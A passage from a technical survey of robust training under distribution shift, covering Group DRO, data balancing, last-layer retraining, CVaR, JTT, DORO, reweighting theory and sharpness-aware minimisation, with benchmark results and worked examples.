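| CelebA, strong weight decay | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
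| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO does not improve on ordinary training under standard regularisation. Their CelebA and MultiNLI results fit that conclusion, but on Waterbirds Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher. With strong regularisation, it was much higher on both image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, and stronger weight decay left worst-group accuracy the same or lower.

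Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the rare image groups. When regularisation stops a network from fitting all the training data, the average loss rises least if the errors fall in the smallest group. With early stopping on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 7.1% for ERM and 74.2% for Group DRO.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, the Group DRO network lost 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 on the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds about 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and about 0.03 to that of the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.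 On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

In a final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method for worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. These gains made the method well known. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points respectively. The Waterbirds result benefits from a validation set in which each type of bird appeared equally often on land and water. An engineer who sets aside part of a skewed training set would have far fewer rare examples to tune on.

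### Balanced sampling and last-layer retraining

If rare groups need more weight, a simpler remedy is to draw examples from every group equally often. In the same comparison, balanced sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, three to six points below Group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM. Some groups are easier to fit than others, so equal weights don't produce equal losses, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the network concentrated too much on the rare group. Group DRO can shift weight away from a group once its loss is low. (The next section explains why fixed weights can also fail for theoretical reasons.)

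Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) were more favourable to balancing in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They balanced classes or groups by reweighting the data or discarding examples from the larger ones, and matched the accuracy of the best specialised methods. Balancing was also faster and added no settings to tune. They found that group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models and much less for training.

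Last-layer retraining changes even less. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) starts from a network trained with ERM. The earlier layers turn an image into numbers called features, and the last layer weighs these features to produce an answer. The method discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. It assumes that the network has already learned to recognise the bird but gives too much weight to the background.

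*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with Group DRO. With retrained last layers, the ERM network reached 91.1% and the Group DRO network 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ERM once both had new last layers. Most of Group DRO's benefit seems to come from weighting the features better in the last layer. If so, an engineer could train once with ERM and use group labels only for the small retraining set.

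Last-layer retraining works only if the network's features are good, and Izmailov and colleagues found that their quality depends heavily on how the network was pretrained. With a stronger pretrained network, ERM followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, higher than Group DRO's results with ResNet-50.

### When a rare group has only eight examples

Even the smallest of these groups had 56 training examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tested the methods with far fewer. It used nine versions of five image datasets, including portraits, tissue samples from two hospitals and simple synthetic squares. Eight versions had 800 training images, with only eight in each rare group, and their validation sets had two images in each rare group.

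Averaged over the nine versions, worst-group accuracy was about 22% before any correction, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after Group DRO. On one version of the hospital images, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%, the best result of any method on that version. But on the two versions of the CelebA hair-colour task it gained only 1.2 and 2.4 points, compared with the 41 points that Sagawa and colleagues had reported with 1,387 blond men in the training set.

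Delzer and Bender give two likely reasons for the modest gains. Eight images cannot represent a varied group, and the networks often classified those eight correctly before the correction began, leaving little loss to reduce. The design also put both methods at a disadvantage. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it started from one already trained with ERM. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images instead of held-out ones. The networks were also not pretrained, so their features were probably poorer than those in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments.

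The best average, about 63%, came from counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not use group labels. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a second network trained on balanced data. This method required the most computation of any in the study.

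Last-layer retraining usually finished within a few passes through the data, ERM usually took well under 300, and group DRO often needed several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand. Sagawa and colleagues' figure of less than 5% extra time is for a single pass, so it can greatly understate the total extra training time. No run took more than two hours, but the training sets were tiny.

Choosing the best model was just as difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky prediction can decide which model is chosen. Collecting more rare examples for validation may therefore help as much as changing the training method.

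### What group labels cost

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and for every validation example used for tuning. These labels are easy to get for the benchmarks. Waterbirds has them because its makers chose the backgrounds, CelebA comes with 40 labelled attributes for each face, and MultiNLI can be labelled by searching for four negation words. Corrupted images are also easy to label if an engineer added the corruption. But a person or another program has to sort photographs from a real foggy road.

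Dividing the data finely can soon produce more groups than there are examples to fill them. With the benchmarks' 15 corruption types and five severities, a task with ten classes has 750 groups, not counting clean images. If 1% of 50,000 training photographs are corrupted, those groups share only 500 examples.

Coarse or slightly wrong groups can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the gender label with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as glasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

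Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which maps the parts of each image that influenced the network's answer and clusters images with similar maps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions, and for neither version of the hair-colour task. In one of the five, only 20% of the images assigned to a rare group belonged there. On the hospital images where Group DRO had reached 75.6% with correct labels, it reached 38.6% with automatic ones, which was worse than no correction.

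Group DRO gave a more encouraging result in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), where it raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. The group label was membership of a subgroup on which the model performed poorly. An automatic search found this subgroup, and manual inspection showed that many of its patients had pacemakers. The gain is small, but it required no hand-labelling of pacemakers and came even though the subgroup missed some pacemaker cases.

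### Groups left off the list

The Group DRO objective includes only the groups that somebody named. Suppose model A from the photograph example is right on 60% of dusty photographs and model B on 40%. If the list contains only clear and foggy photographs, Group DRO selects B for its 60-point advantage in fog, even though B is 20 points less accurate than A on dusty photographs.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a result about such omissions that holds for any division of the population into two or more groups. There is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either the ERM model is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some optimal Group DRO model does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The theorem does not imply that every omission does harm.

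In their experiments, Group DRO with an incomplete list still had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, they revealed either race or gender during training and tuning, then tested on every combination of the two. Group DRO scored about 70% and ERM 41.7%. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, they revealed one identity at a time, such as Black or Muslim, and tested on all the identities. Group DRO scored 63% to 67% and ERM 48%. Average accuracy fell by about eight points on CheXpert and three on CivilComments.

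But group labels may contribute little to the gain. Retraining the classifier on equal numbers of examples from each class, with no group labels in training, reached about 71% on CheXpert and 62% to 63% on CivilComments. Both datasets have very uneven classes, and correcting that imbalance may account for most of the gain. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' finding that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

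### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO can fail even when the list of groups is complete, because it assumes that only the proportions of the groups change. If the "fog" group contains only thin fog in training, giving it more weight does not prepare the network for thick fog. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested this by changing the rare group between training and testing. In its version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, while all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data.

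Other shifts reduced accuracy less. In a set of coloured digits, rotating the rare group's test images by 90 degrees lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 65.9%. On Waterbirds, the rare group contained only waterfowl such as ducks in training and only seabirds in testing. Accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the original split with corrected labels.

To prepare for such shifts, Jo and colleagues put a Wasserstein ball around each group:

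$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_{g=1}^m q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(\theta; z', y)\right]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, $z(x)$ is the features the network passes to its last layer, and $\epsilon$ sets the overall size of the permitted changes. The inner maximisation is adversarial training on features instead of pixels, and the outer one is Group DRO. A group with 100 times fewer examples gets a radius ten times larger, because its training examples represent the whole group less reliably. The formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, since some altered features may not correspond to any real image.

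The combined method reached 72.1% accuracy on the blond men with glasses, 12 points more than Group DRO, and 71.8% on the rotated digits. Its average accuracy on the shifted CelebA data was about one point lower than Group DRO's, and its worst-group accuracy there was 18 points below the 90.4% it had reached without the shift.

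## Robust training when the rare group has no label

Group DRO needs somebody to label every training photograph as clear or foggy. Without those labels, a training algorithm can still give more weight to the photographs with the highest losses. If the model does badly mainly in fog, the extra weight goes mainly to foggy photographs. But a high loss can also come from a wrong class label, and an overparameterised model may fit every training photograph, leaving no high losses.

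### Averaging the worst losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses. Suppose that eight of ten photographs have a loss of 0.1, one has 0.9 and one has 2.1. ERM minimises the mean of all ten, which is 0.38. CVaR with $\alpha=0.2$ is the mean of the worst two, which is 1.5, so a training step on CVaR uses only those two photographs.

CVaR is a form of DRO. Its uncertainty set contains every reweighting in which no example counts for more than $1/\alpha$ times its original share. Here each photograph can go from a tenth of the total weight to at most a half, and the worst case gives a half to each of the two with the highest losses. An equivalent formula avoids the search over reweightings:

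$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\tau}\left\{\tau + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i-\tau,\,0)\right\}$$

Two losses exceed a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5, by 0.4 and 1.6. Dividing the sum of these excesses by $\alpha n = 2$ gives 1.0, and adding the threshold gives 1.5 again.

If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no group can have a higher average loss than the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all examples. CVaR, the average loss on that worst fraction, is therefore an upper bound on the worst group's average loss, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) point out in *DORO*. An engineer needs only a rough estimate of the smallest group's size. But CVaR also protects every other set of examples of that size, and most of these sets are not real groups.

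### Chi-squared DRO and Just Train Twice

Chi-squared DRO replaces the sharp cut-off with weights that rise gradually with the loss. For a ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation, as long as this doesn't require negative weights. The ten losses have a standard deviation of 0.62, so at $\rho=0.5$ the worst case is 1.00. The photograph with a loss of 2.1 counts 3.8 times as much as in ERM, the one with 0.9 counts 1.8 times as much, and the others count about half as much.

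Chi-squared DRO needs a radius of $\frac{1}{2}(1/\alpha-1)^2$ to guarantee protection for any group with a share of at least $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$ the radius is 8, which lets the adversary put all the weight on the single worst photograph. The worst-case loss is then 2.1, compared with 1.5 for CVaR, so chi-squared DRO is more conservative.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) used chi-squared DRO in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, for systems that have no record of which group each user belongs to. They studied models that engineers retrain repeatedly, where ordinary training can widen the gap between groups. For example, if people whom a speech recogniser misunderstands stop using it, the next version has fewer of their recordings to learn from. Chi-squared DRO reduced this growing gap.

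*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a simpler method, JTT. It first trains a network with ERM and strong regularisation, so that the network cannot memorise the rare examples. It then trains a second network, in which each training example that the first network got wrong counts several times.

Suppose the first network performs like model A on the 1,000 photographs. It gets 8 of the 10 corrupted ones wrong and about 10 of the 990 clear ones. Corrupted photographs make up 1% of the data but 44% of the errors. If each error counts 20 times in the second round, the corrupted photographs' share of the total weight rises from 1% to 12%.

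*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compared several methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 (97.1) | 46.9 (95.4) | 57.2 (92.3) |
| CVaR | 75.5 (96.3) | 64.7 (82.2) | 60.2 (92.3) |
| JTT | 86.6 (93.2) | 81.3 (87.6) | 69.4 (90.8) |
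| Balanced classes | 85.8 (93.7) | 80.4 (84.9) | 67.7 (91.7) |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1 (93.2) | 88.4 (92.3) | 70.0 (88.5) |

JTT closed more than three-quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on every dataset, while CVaR closed much less of it. But sampling each class equally came within two points of JTT, and it requires neither group labels nor a second round of training. Some of JTT's gain may therefore come from correcting class imbalance, as seemed likely for Group DRO on CivilComments. Training without group labels also reduced average accuracy more on CelebA, by 7.8 points with JTT compared with 3.1 with Group DRO.

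### When the highest loss is a wrong label

Suppose the photograph with a loss of 2.1 shows a stop sign mislabelled as a speed limit sign. Its loss is high because the model correctly predicts a stop sign. ERM gives this photograph a tenth of the weight, while CVaR gives it half and so pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer.

Zhai and colleagues tested how much such outliers matter on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, both on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 examples in five rounds, each time training a network with ERM and deleting the 200 examples with the highest loss. On the cleaned data, both DRO methods were stable and accurate. This result is ambiguous because the deleted examples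 must have included some that were merely difficult. In a more direct test, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM's accuracy barely fell, but both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), sorts the losses in each batch, discards the top fraction $\epsilon$ and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. In the example, $\epsilon=0.1$ removes the loss of 2.1. The worst fifth of the remaining nine losses then averages 0.54, and more than half of the weight falls on the photograph with a loss of 0.9. DORO repeats the selection for every batch, so an example it skips once can still count later.

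On CelebA, DORO raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% and its average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. On CivilComments, CVaR alone scored 63.9% on the worst group, slightly below ERM's 64.6%, and adding DORO raised this to 68.0%. Chi-squared DRO gained less from DORO, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA went from 67.8% to 68.3%, a change well within the margin of error. Training was steadier with DORO than without it, but still much less steady than with ERM.

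DORO can't distinguish a mislabelled photograph from a correctly labelled foggy one if both have a very high loss. If the photograph with a loss of 2.1 is the only foggy one, DORO discards the example the engineer wanted to keep. On CelebA the best $\epsilon$ was 0.5%, while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so a slightly larger $\epsilon$ could remove that whole group.

The theory has a similar weakness. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss on clean data, Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss of the worst group is at most

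$$\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon},\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\right\}$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the DORO version of CVaR. With a 1% group and 1% outliers, the second term is about $30\sigma$. A group of that size cannot have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}=10\sigma$ anyway, so the bound is useless when wrong labels are as common as the rare group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also criticises the algorithm, which has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data.

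DORO does not entirely remove the need for group labels either. Zhai and colleagues chose among their trained models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Choosing by average accuracy, CVaR or the DORO version of CVaR gave much worse results.

### Restricting the worst case to simple groups

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* handles wrong labels by limiting which examples the adversary can group together. It assumes that real groups can be described simply, such as by a dark background or unusual lighting, and that randomly mislabelled photographs have nothing simple in common. Fog would probably count as simple, since it changes the look of the whole image.

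The adversary is a second, much smaller model. It takes each example's label and its features from the main network's last layer, and gives the example a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to give high weights to examples whose loss exceeds a threshold, with a complexity penalty that keeps it from memorising individual examples. The two models train alternately, and the main network trains on the weighted losses.

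With this restriction, the version whose adversary has one hidden layer reached worst-group accuracies of 86.3% on Waterbirds, 80.9% on CelebA and 68.7% on CivilComments. JTT did about as well on all three, but when the experimenters added random wrong labels to Waterbirds and CelebA, the restricted method had much higher worst-group accuracy than JTT or CVaR. On synthetic data with wrong labels, JTT gave its extra weight mostly to the mislabelled points.

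The method was less useful on shifts that did not come from a known misleading pattern. On satellite images from later years than the training data, accuracy in the worst region was 32.4% with ERM and at most 32.3% with the restricted method. On tissue slides from new hospitals, ERM scored 70.6% and the better restricted version 71.2%, well within the margin of error. JTT and CVaR did worse than ERM on both. Tuning also relied on some group labels in the validation set, although a balanced validation set without them gave decent results on some datasets. (A later section covers SharpDRO, which detects corrupted images by perturbing the model's weights.)

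### When the worst case selects the same model as ERM

Another problem with an unrestricted adversary is that it may not change which model ranks best, even if every label is correct. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for balls based on f-divergences, the family that includes the KL and chi-squared divergences. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, DRO over such a ball ranks models in the same order as ERM, as long as the worst-case loss is below 1.

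Model A makes 17.9 errors on the 1,000 photographs and model B makes 21.8. CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ selects A, as ERM does, even though A fails on 80% of the corrupted photographs. CVaR averages the worst 100 losses, which include every error of either model, so A scores 0.179 and B scores 0.218. All errors have the same loss, so CVaR's adversary raises their weights equally, and only the number of errors matters. DRO over mixes with up to 10% corrupted photographs selected B because its adversary had to raise the weight of all corrupted photographs together, including the ones the model got right.

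In practice, networks train on smoother losses that also depend on how confident each prediction is. Hu and colleagues show that, for two classes, a DRO solution under such a loss is also an ERM solution under a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers without necessarily making it more robust to a shift.

Hu and colleagues compared DRO with ERM using linear models on eight datasets, allowing the shares of either classes or subclasses to change, for a total of 12 comparisons. DRO over a KL ball had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM in all 12, and a higher error rate under the worst mix of classes or subclasses in nine. When the adversary could reweight only whole classes or subclasses, as in Group DRO, error under the worst mix was lower than ERM's in 11 of the 12. On a letter-recognition task with changing subclasses,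 error under the worst mix was 52.1% with ERM, 60.1% with the KL ball and 43.0% when the adversary could reweight only whole subclasses.

These results still allow unrestricted DRO to help, as it did in the comparison above, where CVaR raised the worst-group accuracy of a deep network on CelebA by 18 points. They show that the benefit must come from the smoother loss or the limits of the model, because when the worst case is measured only in errors, there is no reason to prefer a different model from ERM's.

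### A theorem about models that fit every example

Hu and colleagues' theorem is about which model scores best. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, asked which model training actually reaches. They define generalised reweighting as any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses, with weights that may change at every step $t$:

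$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,\ell(\theta; x_i,y_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}=1$$

The definition covers fixed group weights, CVaR, chi-squared DRO, DORO, Group DRO and the second stage of JTT. ERM is the case in which all the weights are equal.

The simplest version of the theorem is about a linear model with more parameters than training examples. The model predicts $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, the sum of the entries of $x$, each multiplied by its weight in $\theta$, and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error. If no training input is a weighted sum of the others and the training loss falls to zero, the final $\theta$ depends on the starting point and the training examples but not on $q$, so ERM reaches the same $\theta$ from the same starting point.

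The reason lies in the form of each update:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\left(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\right)x_i$$

Every update is a combination of the training inputs. Changing $q$ changes the amount of each input in the combination, but it can't add a new direction. For example, if a clear photograph has input $(1,0,1)$ and a foggy one has input $(0,1,1)$, both with a target of 3, training from zero can reach only parameters of the form $(a,b,a+b)$. Fitting both targets requires $2a+b=3$ and $a+2b=3$, so $a=b=1$ and the model must end at $(1,1,2)$. The parameters $(3,3,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$ fit both photographs equally well, but gradient descent from zero can't reach them. Giving the foggy photograph nine times the weight makes the model fit it sooner, but training still ends at $(1,1,2)$.

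Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width $d$ grows, the gap between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks at least as fast as $d^{-1/4}$, for every test input of limited size. The proof requires a small learning rate, unlimited training time, a particular starting point and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU. It also requires the example weights to converge to positive values. This condition is natural for Group DRO but doubtful for CVaR, which gives most examples no weight at any given step.

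The result for classification is narrower. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights of a linear model grow without limit. Under every method that meets the conditions, their direction still approaches that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. But the proof does not extend to unregularised wide networks, because they stop behaving like linear models as their weights grow. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary deep image classifiers, and the claim that they behave similarly rests on experiments such as those of Sagawa and colleagues.

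The paper's experiments use only six MNIST images, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 inputs. With the squared loss, ERM, fixed group weights and Group DRO all reached zero training loss and ended at the same model weights. This confirms the mathematics, but the experiments compare model weights, not accuracy on new images.

### Where the theorem stops applying

Strong regularisation can keep a model from fitting every example. Zhai and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. They proved that if the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, a very wide network's predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so a weak penalty changes little. On the six digits, the three methods still agreed at a penalty strength of 0.1 but differed at 10, where the training loss no longer reached zero.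 This matches Group DRO's need for strong regularisation or early stopping. The comparison in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* used both, which explains how CVaR and JTT could beat ERM there.

The theorem also does not apply to models too small to fit every training example, because the weights then affect their predictions. A model that must predict the same number for two examples, with targets of 0 and 1, cannot fit both. With squared error, it predicts 0.5 if the examples have equal weight and 0.9 if the second has 90% of the weight.

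Another option is to change the loss. The logistic loss falls exponentially as an example moves further to the correct side of the boundary, so multiplying the example's weight by ten has the same effect as shifting the example by a fixed 2.3 units. That shift becomes negligible as the distances grow. The weights keep their influence if the loss falls more slowly, as a power of the distance. On the six digits, the gap between the reweighted and ERM directions stalled at about 0.06 with the logistic loss, when the loss became too small for the computer to represent. With the slower loss, the gap passed 0.22 and was still growing after 10 million passes through the data.

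The final model also depends on the training examples and the starting point, so Zhai and colleagues recommend adding data, including altered copies of existing examples, and starting from a model pretrained on a large dataset. This suggests that collecting or simulating more foggy photographs may help more than reweighting the few available.

The doctoral thesis *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) restates the result that reweighting and ERM produce very similar models unless the engineer uses very strong regularisation, stops training early, or changes the training set. For classification, using a different loss is another exception. The thesis extends the claim to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, provided the training loss reaches zero. That extension is doubtful because Adam rescales the step for each model weight separately and can leave the set of directions on which the proof relies.

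Zhai describes the evidence for reweighting as mixed and calls good performance under distribution shift "extremely hard" to achieve. In the thesis, Zhai also cautions that giving more weight to one kind of data when pretraining a large model does not necessarily improve the model's later performance on that kind of data.

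## Sharpness-aware minimisation under distribution shift

An overparameterised model can fit every training photograph in many different ways, and giving rare photographs more weight often does not change which solution training reaches. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) keeps the weighting of the photographs the same and looks for a solution where the loss stays low even if the model's parameters change slightly. SAM usually improves accuracy on new images that resemble the training images. The evidence that it helps with unfamiliar images is weaker, and researchers disagree about why SAM works.

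### One training step

Searching every displacement of the weights up to length $\rho$ would take far too long, so Foret and colleagues estimate the worst one from a single gradient. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the gradient $g$ of its average loss $L$ at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction of $g$, which is uphill.
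3. Compute a second gradient at this displaced point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The first gradient only determines where to compute the second.

The uphill move comes from a linear approximation, in which the loss after a small displacement $v$ is about $L(\theta) + \langle g, v\rangle$. The product $\langle g,v\rangle$ equals $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $v$, so it is largest when $v$ points the same way as $g$ and has the full length $\rho$, which gives $v = \rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$. If $g=(3,4)$, its length is 5, so a radius of $\rho = 0.1$ gives a displacement of $(0.06, 0.08)$ and an estimated rise in loss of 0.5.

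To save computation, Foret and colleagues also drop a term with second derivatives from the gradient of the loss at the displaced point. The exact gradient includes this term because the displacement depends on the weights. To their surprise, keeping it made the results worse in an initial experiment.

In experiments that split each batch across several processors, SAM worked better when each processor used its own displacement than when all of them shared one. In practice, SAM therefore reduces sharpness on small sets of examples rather than on the whole training set.

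On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SAM reduced the test error of one large network from 19.7% to 14.6%. SAM computes two gradients per step, so Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment did not test whether SAM helps on corrupted images, such as foggy ones.

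### A sharp minimum and a flat one

Suppose a model has a single weight and its loss has two valleys, $50\theta^2$ around $\theta=0$ and $0.1+0.5(\theta-3)^2$ around $\theta=3$. ERM selects $\theta=0$, where the loss is zero. With a SAM radius of 0.1, the highest loss within the radius is $50\times0.1^2=0.5$ around $\theta=0$ and $0.1+0.5\times0.1^2=0.105$ around $\theta=3$. SAM's objective is therefore lower at $\theta=3$, even though the loss itself is higher there. With a radius below about 0.045, SAM's objective is lower at $\theta=0$.

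With a step size of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent reaches $\theta=0$ from anywhere in the sharp valley in one step. SAM, starting at 0.05, moves uphill to 0.15, where the gradient is 15, and applies that gradient from 0.05, which takes it to −0.1. The next update takes it to 0.1, and it then alternates between −0.1 and 0.1. In the flat valley, the same step size brings SAM to within 0.001 of $\theta=3$.

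In a model with only one weight, SAM bounces inside the sharp valley and never gets out. A network has millions of weights, so SAM may drift in other directions towards a flatter region.

SAM's implicit bias also depends on the model being nonlinear. In an overparameterised linear model with squared error, both of SAM's gradients are linear combinations of the training inputs, as are the updates in Zhai and colleagues' theorem on reweighting. So if SAM ends up fitting every example, it reaches the same weights as ERM from the same starting point.

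### Why flatness might help when the data change

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tests the usual argument that a shift in the data changes the loss surface slightly, which should do little harm where the surface is flat. If a shift moved the whole loss curve in the example sideways by 0.1, the loss would be 0.5 for a model at $\theta=0$ and 0.105 for a model at $\theta=3$. These are the same numbers as before because moving the curve has the same effect as moving the model along it.

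Some changes to images have the same effect as changes to the weights. In a linear model that predicts $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, dimming every image by 10% is equivalent to shrinking every weight by 10%. But if the weight vector has length 10, this moves it by a distance of 1, which is 20 times the default radius of 0.05 that Foret and colleagues suggest. Noise that differs from image to image would generally require a different change to the weights for each image.

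A distribution shift can also raise the loss at a minimum instead of moving the minimum to different weights. If fog hides the features a network uses to recognise stop signs, the loss on foggy signs may be high at every nearby setting of the weights, in which case a flat minimum doesn't help.

### What the theory guarantees

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, tried to make the argument rigorous. They divide the possible inputs into $K$ regions and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

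$$L_T(\theta) \;\le\; \hat L_S(\theta) + M d + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $L_T$ is the expected loss after the shift, $\hat L_S$ is the training loss and $M$ is the highest possible loss. The distance $d$ compares how many training examples and how many shifted examples fall in each region, and $\epsilon$ is the most that the loss can vary within a region. If a clear photograph and its slightly foggy version are in the same region, the fog does not increase $d$. Zou and colleagues then show that a flatter model has a lower upper limit on $\epsilon$.

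That last step applies only to networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer is random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. It also measures sharpness as the sum of the curvatures in all directions multiplied by the squared length of the weights, whereas SAM looks for the single worst direction. The bound can also be very loose. With the 1,000 regions and 500 training examples used in one synthetic experiment, its last term alone is about five times the highest possible loss at 95% confidence.

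In an experiment on rotated digits, flatter networks tended to be more accurate at angles missing from the training data. Zou and colleagues trained these networks with ERM, Group DRO and two other methods, but not with SAM.

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive a bound that compares the errors of two models on two distributions. It adds the sharpness of one model, the distance between the models' weights, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions and a sampling term. A flatter model reduces the sharpness term but does not change the Wasserstein term, so the bound does not show that flat models lose less accuracy under a given shift. Their bound for gradual shifts is asymptotically no better than an earlier one that ignores sharpness. They call this mismatch between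 the bound and their experiments the main limitation of their work.

Another approach treats SAM as a form of DRO. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, define a Wasserstein ball that contains distributions over models instead of distributions over data. An adversary chooses the distribution in the ball with the highest average training loss. If the centre of the ball is a single model and no probability may move further than $\rho$, the adversary does best by putting all the probability on the model with the highest loss within that distance, and the objective is exactly SAM's. In the same way, adversarial training (AT) is DRO with a limit on how far each input may move.

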